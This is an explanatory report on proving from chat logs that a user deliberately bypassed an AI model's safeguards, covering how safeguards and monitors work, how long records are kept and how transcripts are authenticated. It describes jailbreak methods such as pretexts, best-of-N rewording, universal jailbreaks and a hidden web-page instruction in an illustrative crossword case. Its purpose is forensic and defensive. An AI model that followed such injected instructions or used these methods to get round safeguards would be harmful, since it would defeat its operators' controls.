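# Proving from chat logs that a user deliberately bypassed an AI model's safeguards

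## What has to be proved to show that a bypass was deliberate?

A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is an AI program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Companies that run these models prohibit some uses, such as planning violence or developing weapons, and build in safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving prohibited help. Safeguards can fail on their own or because someone deliberately bypasses them. When a model has given help it should have refused, the company may want to know which happened before it closes an account, and a court may want to know before it decides who is to blame for what followed. Both will look at the conversation log, which is the stored record of the user's prompts, the model's replies, and associated data such as times, account, model version and filter results.

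The accusation that someone deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards contains four separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. Knowing roughly how the safeguards work makes it easier to tell these claims apart.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Companies rely on three kinds of safeguard. The first is trained refusal. Developers train a model on human ratings of its answers until it tends to turn down requests for prohibited help. They also construct their own attacks and train the model to handle them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks. This training does not guarantee refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests built to extract help with cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Whether a prompt was refused therefore depends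 a good deal on which model received it.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. OpenAI's 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 family (a safety report that accompanies a release) describes a typical arrangement. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model checks the exchange, assigns the reply to a threat category, and blocks it if that category is high-risk. Two of the three models in the family also have their internal activity checked while they compose an answer. A suspicious pattern pauses the reply until another program clears or blocks it.

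Account enforcement applies to users rather than single messages. When an account passes a set threshold of risky activity, OpenAI may review it automatically and, in some cases, manually. The company can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, or suspend or ban it.

Companies combine these layers because none is reliable alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can sometimes get harmful answers just by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and developers still cannot fully prevent models from helping with even well-known and overtly harmful acts.

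A successful bypass is commonly called a "jailbreak". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the word in its glossary of attacks on AI systems as an attack by the system's main user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly defines jailbreaks as prompts "designed to circumvent" the model's refusal training. These definitions suit engineers, who mostly study attacks that somebody wrote on purpose, but an investigator who calls a prompt a jailbreak in this sense has already assumed the intention that needs proving. It is safer to define a jailbreak by its effect, as an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards should have prevented. This definition leaves open what the user had in mind. Deliberate circumvention is narrower, and means bypassing a safeguard while knowing of it and intending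 to get past it.

### Four claims in one accusation

Suppose a newspaper runs a chatbot to help readers with its weekend crossword. The newspaper has trained the model to give hints but withhold solutions until Sunday. A filter scans replies for the answers, and the newspaper closes the accounts of readers who get round the rule. On Friday a reader, Dana, asks for the answer to 14 across. The model declines and explains that solutions appear on Sunday. Dana writes back that she edits the crossword and has to check the solutions page before it goes to print. The model gives her the answer, "marzipan", and the filter lets the reply through.

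The newspaper accuses Dana of deliberately bypassing its safeguards. To make that good, it has to establish that:

1. the record of the conversation is genuine, and complete enough to bear the reading that the newspaper gives it;
2. Dana wrote the prompts;
3. the prompts in fact got past a safeguard;
4. Dana knew of the safeguard and meant to get past it.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

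The chat record has to be authentic and complete. Even if Dana did everything the newspaper suspects, the newspaper cannot prove it when the only evidence is a text file from a former friend of hers, who could have typed it from memory or made it up. A genuine record can also mislead if part of it is missing. Without the opening exchange, nothing shows that the chatbot had told Dana about the Sunday rule, and her message about being the editor looks like a simple introduction. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) cites legal scholars who say that for evidence to count as reliable, "there must be no doubt over its authenticity and integrity", a standard few business records would meet if a court took it literally.

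Or the record is perfect and comes straight from the newspaper's servers, but Dana's brother was using the family tablet, on which she was still logged in. He, not Dana, knowingly lied to the chatbot to get the answer. Contracts often make the account holder responsible anyway. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), which govern a version of ChatGPT for schools, forbid teachers to share their login details and make them "responsible for all activities that occur" under the account. Such a clause determines who bears the consequences under the contract, but it is not evidence of who typed the messages, and a person's intention can be inferred only from words that person wrote.

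The claim that an accuser is most likely to take for granted is that the prompts got past a safeguard. A refusal followed by a new approach and then an answer can look like a bypass even when it isn't one. Suppose that the newspaper had moved publication of the solutions forward to Friday noon, and the chatbot refused Dana's first request by mistake. Her story about being the editor was a pretext, a false reason meant to make a prohibited request look legitimate, and she intended to cheat. She still didn't get past a safeguard, because the answer was already available to anyone.

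In OpenAI's tests, the older GPT-5.4 Thinking model wrongly refused about 30% of harmless biology questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1%. A user of the older model who reworded a refused question and got an answer may only have been working around the model's mistake.

Safeguards also fail to stop requests they should have stopped. When OpenAI ran the GPT-5.6 monitoring system on a set of high-risk examples, it caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The set was deliberately hard and included many borderline conversations, so the fifth of cybersecurity cases it missed is not the share of dangerous exchanges missed in daily use. The model itself also sometimes fails to refuse. On the most severe category of biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an unsafe answer nearly 6% of the time. Prohibited help in a log is therefore weak evidence that the user did anything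 special to obtain it. If the crossword chatbot would have given "marzipan" to one in five readers who asked plainly, getting that answer to a plain question does not show that a reader bypassed its safeguards.

What counts as prohibited can also differ between accounts. OpenAI runs access programmes under which vetted security researchers and biologists may get help that its systems block for everyone else, and it makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. Two people can therefore send identical prompts and receive identical replies when only one of them has got past a safeguard. The examiner can't tell which from the text alone and needs to know the settings that applied to the account when the prompt was sent.

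It remains to prove what Dana knew and intended. If she does edit the crossword, her message was true, and she may reasonably have assumed that a rule for readers did not apply to staff. In that case, if the newspaper forbids the chatbot to give solutions to anyone, she bypassed a safeguard without intending to.

In another version of the case, Dana sends no suspicious message at all. She asks the chatbot to summarise a fan's web page about the puzzle, and somebody has hidden an instruction in the page telling any AI model that reads it to print the solutions. Engineers call this prompt injection, in which a model reads instructions hidden in other material and may follow them as if the user had given them. NIST classes this case as indirect because the attacker controls an outside source and not the conversation. The log is authentic, Dana typed every message under her name, and the reply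 did break the Sunday rule, but she had no idea this was happening. An investigator can discover that only if the log records prompt provenance, meaning whether each instruction came from the user, the application, an outside document or the model itself.

A user can also know about a rule without meaning to break it. Dana learned from the refusal on Friday that a rule existed, but that does not make everything she typed afterwards an attempt to break it. Which features of a conversation do indicate such an attempt is a large, separate question.

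### Intending a bypass and intending a crime

If all four claims are true, Dana meant to get past a safeguard, but they don't show what she wanted the answer for. Her purpose doesn't matter if she asked for help with a crossword. If she asked for instructions for breaking into a computer network, the whole case may depend on her purpose, which is a separate intention and has to be proved separately.

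Researchers who test safeguards fully intend to bypass them, but usually have no criminal intention. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had four private organisations attack its safeguards over more than a month. It let them read the monitoring program's reasoning and see how the filters labelled each attempt, which a real attacker could not do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had similar access. In every round of testing, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, meaning jailbreaks that work on many different requests without redesign, and it often needed only hours. Out of context, the institute's logs would look like the work of a determined and skilful criminal. Members of the public also test safeguards, and one project gathered more than 60,000 of their successful attacks on leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A hobbyist who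 tries the same thing without permission may be breaking the provider's rules, but may only want to see whether it works.

A person planning a crime may have no reason to bypass a model's safeguards. Malkin describes several criminal cases in which the authorities used a suspect's chatbot history, and mentions no bypass in any of them. Ja-Zion Robertson, an 18-year-old in Virginia who received 25 years for first-degree murder, had asked Snapchat's chatbot what would happen if he shot people who came onto his property "with hostile intent". Ryan Schaefer, whom investigators linked to a spree of vandalism, had asked ChatGPT whether he would go to jail and told it that he had been smashing windscreens. Neither man disguised his messages, and a prosecutor can use them to argue about intention or motive without considering the safeguards.

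It is therefore risky to infer that someone intended to commit a crime because they intended to bypass a safeguard, or the reverse. Someone who lied to a model to get details of a burglary may have been writing a novel and lost patience with refusals. Someone later convicted of burglary may have asked for a burglary story months earlier because they wanted a story. A proven bypass can still matter in a criminal case, because a person who worked to get past a refusal will find it hard to claim that they had no warning. But this only helps to show what they knew about the provider's rules, and falls well short of showing that they planned an offence.

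### How much proof each decision needs

How sure the decision-maker has to be depends on what is at stake. For an account ban, the provider sets its own threshold. The OpenAI terms for teachers let the company suspend or delete an account "if we determine" that the holder broke the rules, and the holder can appeal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag accounts and trained staff then assess the conversation in context, because the systems may pick up a worrying signal without capturing the user's intent. None of this commits the company to a stated degree of certainty. The policy also covers "attempts to circumvent our safeguards", so a ban may not require a successful bypass. Under a rule like that, the newspaper could close Dana's account for lying about being the editor, even if the solutions had been public since noon.

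A civil court decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. The claim might be that a user broke a contract, since terms of use commonly forbid bypassing safeguards. Or a company sued over harmful answers might blame the user for extracting them. The court can find against Dana even if it has quite serious doubts about her brother and the tablet.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The bypass is seldom an element unless the offence consists of getting past a technical barrier, in which case the brother would be a real obstacle. Otherwise, the bypass is one piece of evidence among others, and a jury unsure about it could still convict on the rest. The same log can therefore be more than enough for a ban, enough for a civil judgment, and either insufficient or unnecessary for a criminal conviction.

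A newspaper may be fairly confident about the record, the author, the bypass and the motive when it considers each separately, but it has to be less confident that it is right about all four.

Forensic scientists weigh a single item from a log by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the item is if the bypass was deliberate than if it was not. The closer the ratio is to one, the less the item should change anyone's mind, even if it looks damning. Dana's claim to be the editor has a high ratio if the newspaper's staff never use the public chatbot, because then almost nobody would make the claim honestly. The ratio is much lower if the real editors use the chatbot every week.

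## What records does a conversation leave, and how long do they last?

Many conversation logs disappear after about a month, but several parties may hold a copy. If Dana used the newspaper's crossword chatbot on a tablet, the company whose model powers the chatbot may have her messages, the newspaper probably has them too, and some of the text may remain on the tablet. If the chatbot opened a web page for her, the server hosting that page may have recorded the visit. These records differ in what they contain and how long they last.

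### The provider's servers

The provider is usually the best source of records, because every prompt passes through its servers and its filters run there. OpenAI says its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, replies and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Classifier outputs matter because a transcript may not show every refusal. A model's own refusal appears in the conversation, but when a separate filter stops a reply, the user may see only an error message, and the filter's result may be the only record of the reason.

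Providers publish less about how long they keep a chat's technical details than about how long they keep its text. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers the consumer versions of Claude, sets periods for the text of chats and for safety scores. It sets none for network addresses, the version of the model that answered, or the safeguards in force on the account. An examiner needs the last two to work out whether a prompt bypassed a safeguard, and can't assume that the provider keeps them as long as the text.

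How long a chat's text lasts depends first on how the person accessed the model. A consumer's saved chat stays on the account until the user deletes it, even if it is archived, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A deleted chat disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations and for chats already de-identified and separated from the account. Temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, may stay on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days. Anthropic also removes deleted Claude chats from its storage within 30 days.

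Related material sometimes remains after a chat is deleted. ChatGPT can save uploaded or generated files separately, and deleting the conversation doesn't delete them. An investigator might therefore find a prohibited document without the prompts that would show how the user got it. Anthropic keeps data associated with user feedback for five years, so someone who pressed the thumbs-down button on a refusal may have preserved the refusal. If users let the company train on their chats, it may also keep copies without identifying details for up to five years, but those are of little use for proving what a particular person did.

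Businesses generally reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send prompts to the model company's software. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of this traffic for up to 30 days by default, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for prompts and replies. Some features keep records until the customer deletes them. OpenAI has one that stores whole conversations this way, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a service for running AI agents that does the same with session transcripts. Two programs built on the same model can therefore leave records that last for very different periods, so the investigator has to find out which features each program used.

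It may also be unclear which company to ask. Many businesses buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon's Bedrock and the version that Google manages, the cloud company processes the data and its retention rules apply. Google also sells a version that Anthropic manages, where Anthropic's rules apply. In Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic processes the data, but the customer configures retention separately for each Azure subscription, so one team's prompts could be logged while those of another team at the same firm are not.

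### When a filter flags the conversation

Anthropic keeps a conversation far longer if its automated systems flag it as breaking the usage policy. For both consumers and businesses, it may then keep the prompts and replies for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, though it may delete them sooner. OpenAI reserves the right to keep API logs beyond 30 days where the law requires it or where this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people, but it gives no upper limit.

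A safety score can thus be kept five years longer than the conversation, but on its own it is weak evidence. It shows only that a program put the exchange in a prohibited category. In Dana's case, it might show that the filter detected a crossword solution in a reply, but not whether she had lied about being the editor or had merely asked for a summary of a web page that contained a hidden instruction.

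Keeping flagged chats longer also skews which records survive. Some of the most effective bypasses will leave the shortest-lived records, because a chat that gets past the filters may never be flagged and would then expire on the ordinary schedule. The skew can also hurt innocent people. If a thriller writer works through an API, the weeks of harmless drafting that would explain a gruesome request may be gone after 30 days, while the request itself stays on file for two years.

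### Zero data retention and the rule of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention to approved customers, but not to consumer accounts. Under this arrangement, the provider processes a prompt and returns the reply without storing either. Some businesses want this because they handle medical records, legal advice or trading plans that they don't want a provider to store.

The name slightly overstates the arrangement. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and may keep the text itself where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner identifies as potential child sexual abuse material, for staff to review. It also still produces administrative audit logs, which record events such as changes to users and access keys but contain no prompts. These logs could help show who created the key that a suspicious program used,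 even when OpenAI can't tell what prompts the program sent.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic restricted zero retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' storage of prompts and replies for Mythos-class models, and for later models with similar capabilities, on every platform that offers them. The class includes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model, though Fable 5 has stricter safeguards. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

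The company's main reason is that some attacks only become visible across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that discards each request after checking it cannot compare it with later ones. Espionage or extortion campaigns split into harmless-looking tasks also become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) adds that some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without a record of how the account is normally used.

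Anthropic designed the rule for detection, but it also helps with proof. A user who rewords a request once after a refusal may honestly be trying to be clearer, but two hundred rewordings in an evening are much harder to explain that way. An investigator can count them only if somebody stored the whole series.

Many customers in regulated industries found it difficult to use models with this requirement. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until it was ready. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the new system entered public beta in late November. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that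 traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. If they find something, they create a case file for the customer's security team. The file contains no prompts or replies, and no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations.

OpenAI had previewed a similar design in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the underlying conversation, for instance to appeal a ban.

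Under both systems, the provider may know that something suspicious happened but be unable to produce any of the conversation. A bank can still investigate one of its own traders, because the bank has the log. But if the suspect runs the company that holds the log, the suspect controls access to the conversation needed to prove deliberate circumvention. The provider can still act on the alert.

### Businesses and other servers in between

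Even without these systems, a business that builds on a model often has the fuller record. Most API exchanges are stateless, meaning the model's servers don't carry the conversation over from one message to the next. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) explains that the application stores the history and resends it with every call. When Dana writes her second message, the newspaper's software has to send her first message and the refusal again with it.

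The newspaper also has information about Dana that the provider lacks. Her messages reach the provider under the newspaper's access key, and normally from the newspaper's servers, so the provider's log identifies the newspaper. The newspaper's own systems can record which reader had logged in and from which network address. For customers with its older form of zero retention, Anthropic rejects requests that come directly from a web browser, so a website has to relay them through its own servers.

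However, the newspaper may lack the provider's filter scores, and its log may be incomplete. Applications commonly add their own instructions to what a user types. If the newspaper saved only Dana's words, an examiner could not tell whether the chatbot had instructions to withhold solutions from everyone or only from readers. Each business decides for itself how long to keep such logs.

Companies that give employees chat accounts have further records, if they collected them. OpenAI keeps logs on its compliance platform for 30 days and advises customers who want a longer record to download them continuously. It also logs every authenticated request to the compliance interface, so a company that deletes an employee's chats through it leaves a record of the request. Anthropic's equivalent service has an activity feed that goes back six years. By default, it also keeps for six years the transcripts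 of sessions on employees' own machines in Claude Code, a programming agent, and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. The service does not capture local sessions under zero retention, and transcripts of cloud agent sessions have no default retention period. A question an employee asks Claude Code might therefore remain in a transcript until 2032, while the same question sent through the plain API could be deleted within a month.

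When a model searches the web, opens a page or calls an outside tool, it can also leave records on servers that belong to neither the provider nor the business. Both providers warn that third parties keep data under their own policies. Anthropic notes that website publishers may retain the address of each page its model fetched, along with other details of the request. In the version of Dana's case where a fan's page contained a hidden instruction, the page's server log could show that the chatbot opened the page a second before it printed the solutions. That would strongly support her account, especially alongside a copy of the page from that day. But whoever planted the instruction may also control the server, and could have edited the page or the log since.

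Attackers may also run their own servers. Pogorelec mentions an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A model itself retains nothing between sessions, so an agent like this needs a file or database to store what it has collected. If investigators seize that storage, they may find plans and instructions that no single provider log contains. If the attacker relayed prompts through a rented server, the AI provider's log will show that server's network address, and the server's own records may be the only ones that show who connected to it.

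### What remains on the user's device

For most chatbots, the user's computer is a secondary source of chat records. OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?* says, for example, that files a user uploads in ChatGPT's Mac application are stored in the cloud, not on the computer. The computer can still hold traces that help when the provider's copy is gone.

Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, looked for such traces on a single Windows 11 computer. They acted out several crimes in the app, including writing a phishing email, and copied the computer's memory and disk, recorded its network traffic, and compared its state before and after they removed the app. Text from the email ChatGPT had produced was in the memory and remained there after the removal, as long as nobody had restarted the computer.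 The Windows registry, a database of settings for the system and its programs, contained signs of the app that survived both its removal and a shutdown. From the disk, the team reconstructed a timeline and recovered prompt history. The network recording showed the addresses of the servers involved, but only for traffic after the team started recording.

These traces differ greatly in value as evidence. A registry entry shows that someone installed ChatGPT, and network traffic shows that the computer contacted its servers, but neither shows whether the user attempted a jailbreak. The recovered text comes much closer to proving one. In the email scenario, ChatGPT first refused and then answered a reworded request, but the study describes only the answer as a trace in memory. An investigator would also need the refusal to prove a bypass.

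The team also examined the archive that users can export from their ChatGPT accounts, which contained prompts, timestamps and user details. This archive is the provider's copy, and obtaining it requires access to the account. The study gives no recovery rates and did not test encrypted drives, so it shows that useful traces can exist on a computer but not how often an investigator will find them.

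### Models that run on the user's own computer

If the model runs on the user's computer, that computer may be the only place to look for records of the conversation. Anyone can download an openly released model and run it with free software. No prompt is sent to a company, so there is no provider log, and no retention rule or court order can create one. There is also no account to ban and usually no outside filter, so the only safeguard may be the refusals that the developer trained into the model, if it has any.

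Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested what three popular programs, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, leave behind. He installed each one on clean Windows and Linux virtual machines, for six set-ups in all. He ran the same ten-prompt script on each set-up, shut the machine down normally and searched an image of its disk. The script mixed simple questions with requests for code, and included unusual keywords that would be easy to find later.

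LM Studio, which has a graphical chat window, left all ten prompts and their replies, with times, model names and settings. Ollama left all the prompts typed at its command line but none of the replies, and its history file did not record prompts that arrived from other programs. If a llama.cpp user included the prompt in the command that started the program, the operating system's command history contained it. If the user typed it into a running session, Murtuza recovered nothing from the disk, and only a copy of the computer's memory taken during the session might have preserved it.

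A history without the model's replies is hard to use as evidence of a bypass. Prompts from Ollama might show that someone asked the same thing in five different ways, but not whether the model refused the first four. The user could equally have got an answer each time and wanted a better one.

Murtuza suggests that a suspect's choice of a program that keeps few records could itself indicate technical skill and awareness of forensic methods. This inference is weak because, by his own account, nearly all local tools are built on llama.cpp, and programmers have ordinary reasons to use it directly.

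LangurTrace, a free tool by Jeong and colleagues, collects and sorts such records automatically. They first worked out what six programs store on Windows by repeating every type of action at least 50 times, then tested the tool on those programs. In the final test, they held 100 chats in each of the five programs that keep chats and deleted half of them through the program's own menus. The tool recovered every chat they had not deleted. Of the 50 deleted chats in each program, it recovered all from Jan, whose detailed activity log had also captured the conversations, and 29 from Chatbox, which makes backup copies from time to time. It recovered none from LM Studio, Msty or GPT4All.

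A zero here means only that LangurTrace found nothing. The tool doesn't search memory, Windows' stored snapshots of the disk, or the data that a deleted file can leave on a drive. Murtuza considers LM Studio's chat files highly recoverable from the space that deletion frees up, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Both used software versions from 2025, and an update can change where a program keeps its records or whether it keeps them. Recovering a file also doesn't establish that an examiner can trust it, because the computer's owner could have edited it.

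Local records may be more useful than a provider's log for retesting the model a suspect used. LangurTrace recovered the download history of deleted models from four of the five programs where the team tested this. In LM Studio, the history includes the model's web address and a digital fingerprint of the file. An examiner may be able to use these to obtain the identical model and give it the suspect's prompts. If the model answers the plainest version of the request without objection, the user had no refusal to get past. With a commercial chatbot, the provider may have changed or retired the model by the time an examiner tries this.

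An investigator should also check where a program on the computer sends its prompts, because some of the same applications can connect to a commercial model with an access key. The provider may then keep an API log for up to 30 days, while the lasting history is on the user's machine. These conversations will not normally appear in the user's chat history on the provider's website, even if both belong to one account.

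### A report on day 45

Suppose someone appears to bypass a model's safeguards, and a colleague reports it to the provider 45 days later. Under the published rules, which records the provider still has depends mainly on the account type and on whether the conversation triggered a filter at the time.

| The conversation on day 0 | What the provider normally has on day 45 | Other places to look |
|---|---|---|
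| Saved consumer chat, no flag | The full text, until the user deletes it | The user's device |
| Consumer chat, no flag, deleted by the user on day 1 | No text after about day 31 | The device, and any files saved separately |
| Claude chat that a filter flagged | The text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven | The device or the business's systems |
| API conversation, no flag | No text after day 30, unless a feature stored it | The business's own logs |
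| Mythos-class model under the 30-day rule, no flag | No text once the 30 days are over | The business's own logs |
| Zero data retention, no exception | No text at any point, though Anthropic may have classifier results | The business's own logs or customer-held storage |

The deletion period runs from the day the user deletes the chat. If the user in the second row had waited until day 40, the text might still be on the provider's servers until day 70. If a filter had flagged the chat on day 0, deleting it might have made no difference, since Anthropic reserves the right to keep conversations as necessary to combat policy violations.

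The June 2026 rule does not help with this report. Thirty days give automated systems time to compare requests and detect a pattern, but if they detect none, the text is deleted two weeks before the colleague makes the report. Had the report arrived on day 25, the provider could have preserved the conversation. Both companies reserve the right to keep data longer for legal reasons, and a US court once ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted. On day 45, a similar order can preserve the saved chat in the first row and the flagged chat in the third, but it can't recover the others.

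## How can a transcript be shown to be genuine and complete?

A transcript is the readable text of a conversation, which may be only part of the log. Anyone who relies on one has to show that nobody invented or altered it, and that nothing is missing that would change its meaning. Proving that a transcript is genuine is fairly routine if the provider still has the conversation. Proving that it is complete is harder, because a genuine transcript may still lack the instruction that explains the model's reply.

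### Screenshots, links, exports and certified records

Suppose the newspaper's evidence against Dana starts with a screenshot from her former friend that shows her telling the chatbot she edits the crossword. A screenshot is the weakest form of chat evidence because anyone can fake one in minutes, and even a genuine one shows only what fitted on the screen. It still has some value if the friend testifies that he took it, or if its details match a record he could not have seen.

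A shared link is better, because it opens a copy of the conversation on the provider's own website, where the friend can't edit it. But the user chose what to share and when, so later messages may be missing. The page may also disappear if the user withdraws the link, so an investigator should save a dated copy immediately.

A user's export also comes from the provider, but the user can edit the file after downloading it. The export is much stronger evidence if the investigator watched the download or the provider can confirm the contents.

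Traces on a device are harder to fake, because a forger would have to make the disk, the memory and the operating system's records agree. But they are fragmentary, and may include an answer without the refusal that came before it.

The strongest single source is usually a record that the provider retrieves from its own servers and certifies. The provider may be the only one with the filter results, and it has no stake in a dispute between Dana and a newspaper. But if someone sues the provider over a harmful answer, it would benefit from showing that the user got the answer by deceit.

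Two copies held by different parties are better evidence than either alone. Since the newspaper's software resends the conversation with every message, its log and the provider's should contain the same exchange. If someone at the newspaper deleted the refusal from its log, comparing the two would reveal the deletion, as long as the provider still had its copy.

### Hashes, chain of custody and tamper-evident logs

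Once an investigator has a record, hashing can show that it hasn't changed since. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice construct another file with the same hash. Dana's log might travel like this:

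1. An engineer at the provider exports the conversation and computes its hash.
2. She writes down the hash, her name, the time, and the search she used to find the conversation.
3. The newspaper's lawyer receives the file, computes the hash again, checks that it matches, and signs for the file.
4. The lawyer locks the original away and gives an examiner a copy, which the examiner also checks. The examiner notes every operation performed on it.
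5. At trial, Dana's expert computes the hash of the exhibit and compares it with the one the engineer wrote down.

The chain of custody is the written record of who held the file, when, and what they did with it. If the hashes stop matching, this record helps investigators find where the change happened.

Matching hashes show that the exhibit is the file the engineer exported. They don't show that its contents were true, since a text file that Dana's friend made up would also produce matching hashes. They also don't show that the engineer found the whole conversation, so she should record her search.

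The conversation may also have sat on a server for weeks before step 1, and an employee or intruder could have altered it there. Tamper-evident logging makes such changes detectable by including in each new entry the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the first entry is Dana's request, the second is the refusal, and the third is her claim to be the editor. If someone later removes the refusal, the third entry will contain a hash that matches nothing in the log. To hide the removal, they would have to recompute the third entry and every entry after it.

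A person who controls the entire log can rewrite both the entries and their hashes. The usual remedy is to deposit the latest hash with an outside party at regular intervals, so that a rewritten log will conflict with the deposited hashes. The outside party can't learn anything about the text from the hashes. This method can't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or an event that the software never recorded.

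Researchers have proposed logs of this kind for language models. In 2024, *Towards Large Language Model (LLM) Forensics Using LLM-based Invocation Log Analysis* argued for logging each call to a model so that investigators could examine prompt injections afterwards. Tziakouris and Biasiotto (2025), in *A Forensic Logging Framework for LLMs*, argue that existing systems fail to give investigators reliable records, and propose a log with cryptographic protection. It would record prompts, replies and tool calls in order, with times, the model version and the context in which the model ran, and would allow selective redaction for privacy. Their proposal is not evidence that any provider's log already works this way.

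### What courts require

In US federal courts, *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence* requires a party that offers an item to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims it is. The UNC School of Government, which trains public officials in North Carolina, describes this burden as very low and says that the party needs to make only a prima facie showing, meaning enough evidence to support the claim if nobody rebuts it.

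The rule lists ten ways to meet the test, as examples, and three of them suit chats well:

- A witness with knowledge can identify the item. Dana's friend could testify that he sat beside her and photographed the screen.
- The item's contents and other distinctive characteristics can identify it, taken together with the circumstances. The chat might mention a misprint that only a few people had seen by Friday.
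- Someone can describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result. An engineer could explain how the provider's servers record each message.

The evidence the newspaper needs depends on what it claims the log is. Authenticating the log as "messages Dana wrote" is harder than authenticating it as "messages sent from Dana's account", because the newspaper also needs evidence about who was typing.

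Since December 2017, two further rules have often let a written certificate replace the engineer's testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains that a certificate has to contain what a witness would have had to say in court. A bare statement that the log is accurate isn't enough. The certifier should state their qualifications and the process they followed, and the other side must receive the certificate and the record in advance so it can challenge them. For a copy, the certifier can state that they compared its hash with the original's and found them identical.

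To meet the "accurate result" requirement in Rule 902(13), a chatbot provider has to show that its servers accurately recorded the reply, not that the reply was true. If the chatbot had wrongly answered "macaroon", the log would still be an accurate record of what it wrote. Similarly, a certificate may establish that the filter gave Dana's message a score of 0.9, but not that the score was right.

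A valid certificate doesn't get the log into evidence by itself. Joseph stresses that it establishes only authenticity, and that the rules on hearsay and relevance still apply, as do constitutional protections in criminal cases. The judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find the log genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is.

Under Rule 1001, a printed chat log counts as an original if it accurately reflects the stored information. If a user reworded a request two hundred times, Rule 1006 lets a party present the series as a chart, as long as the other side can examine the underlying messages.

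US rulemakers have considered making these rules stricter because of deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) describes an unapproved draft Rule 901(c), which would first require the party alleging a deepfake to produce evidence of one. In May, the committee's *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) put the problem off for further study, and by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reported that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. That figure is weak evidence about chat transcripts, since they can be faked without AI.

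Canada has taken a similar approach. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises new guidance for judges, which isn't binding and creates no new law. Under the guidance, judges should apply the existing principles of authentication, reliability and chain of custody, and let the parties test evidence by cross-examination. It also warns that people may present fakes as genuine or dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case, the court acknowledged that deepfakes are real and getting better, but it dismissed claims that police body-camera footage had been tampered with because nothing supported them. By the same reasoning, Dana could not discredit a well-documented log just by pointing out that chat text is easy to fake. Ontario is going further for civil cases, where a committee has drafted specific rules on AI-generated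 evidence (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

### What a genuine transcript may leave out

A transcript can pass all these tests and still mislead. The most important omission is often the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the user types anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives an example from May 2025, when a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone reading only one of those chats might have wondered what the user had done to provoke it.

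Memory causes a similar problem, because some chatbots carry information from one conversation into later ones. If Dana had told the crossword chatbot in March that she was the editor, Friday's transcript might contain only a plain request and the answer. The pretext would be in the March conversation, and an examiner who didn't know about the chatbot's memory would conclude that she hadn't used one.

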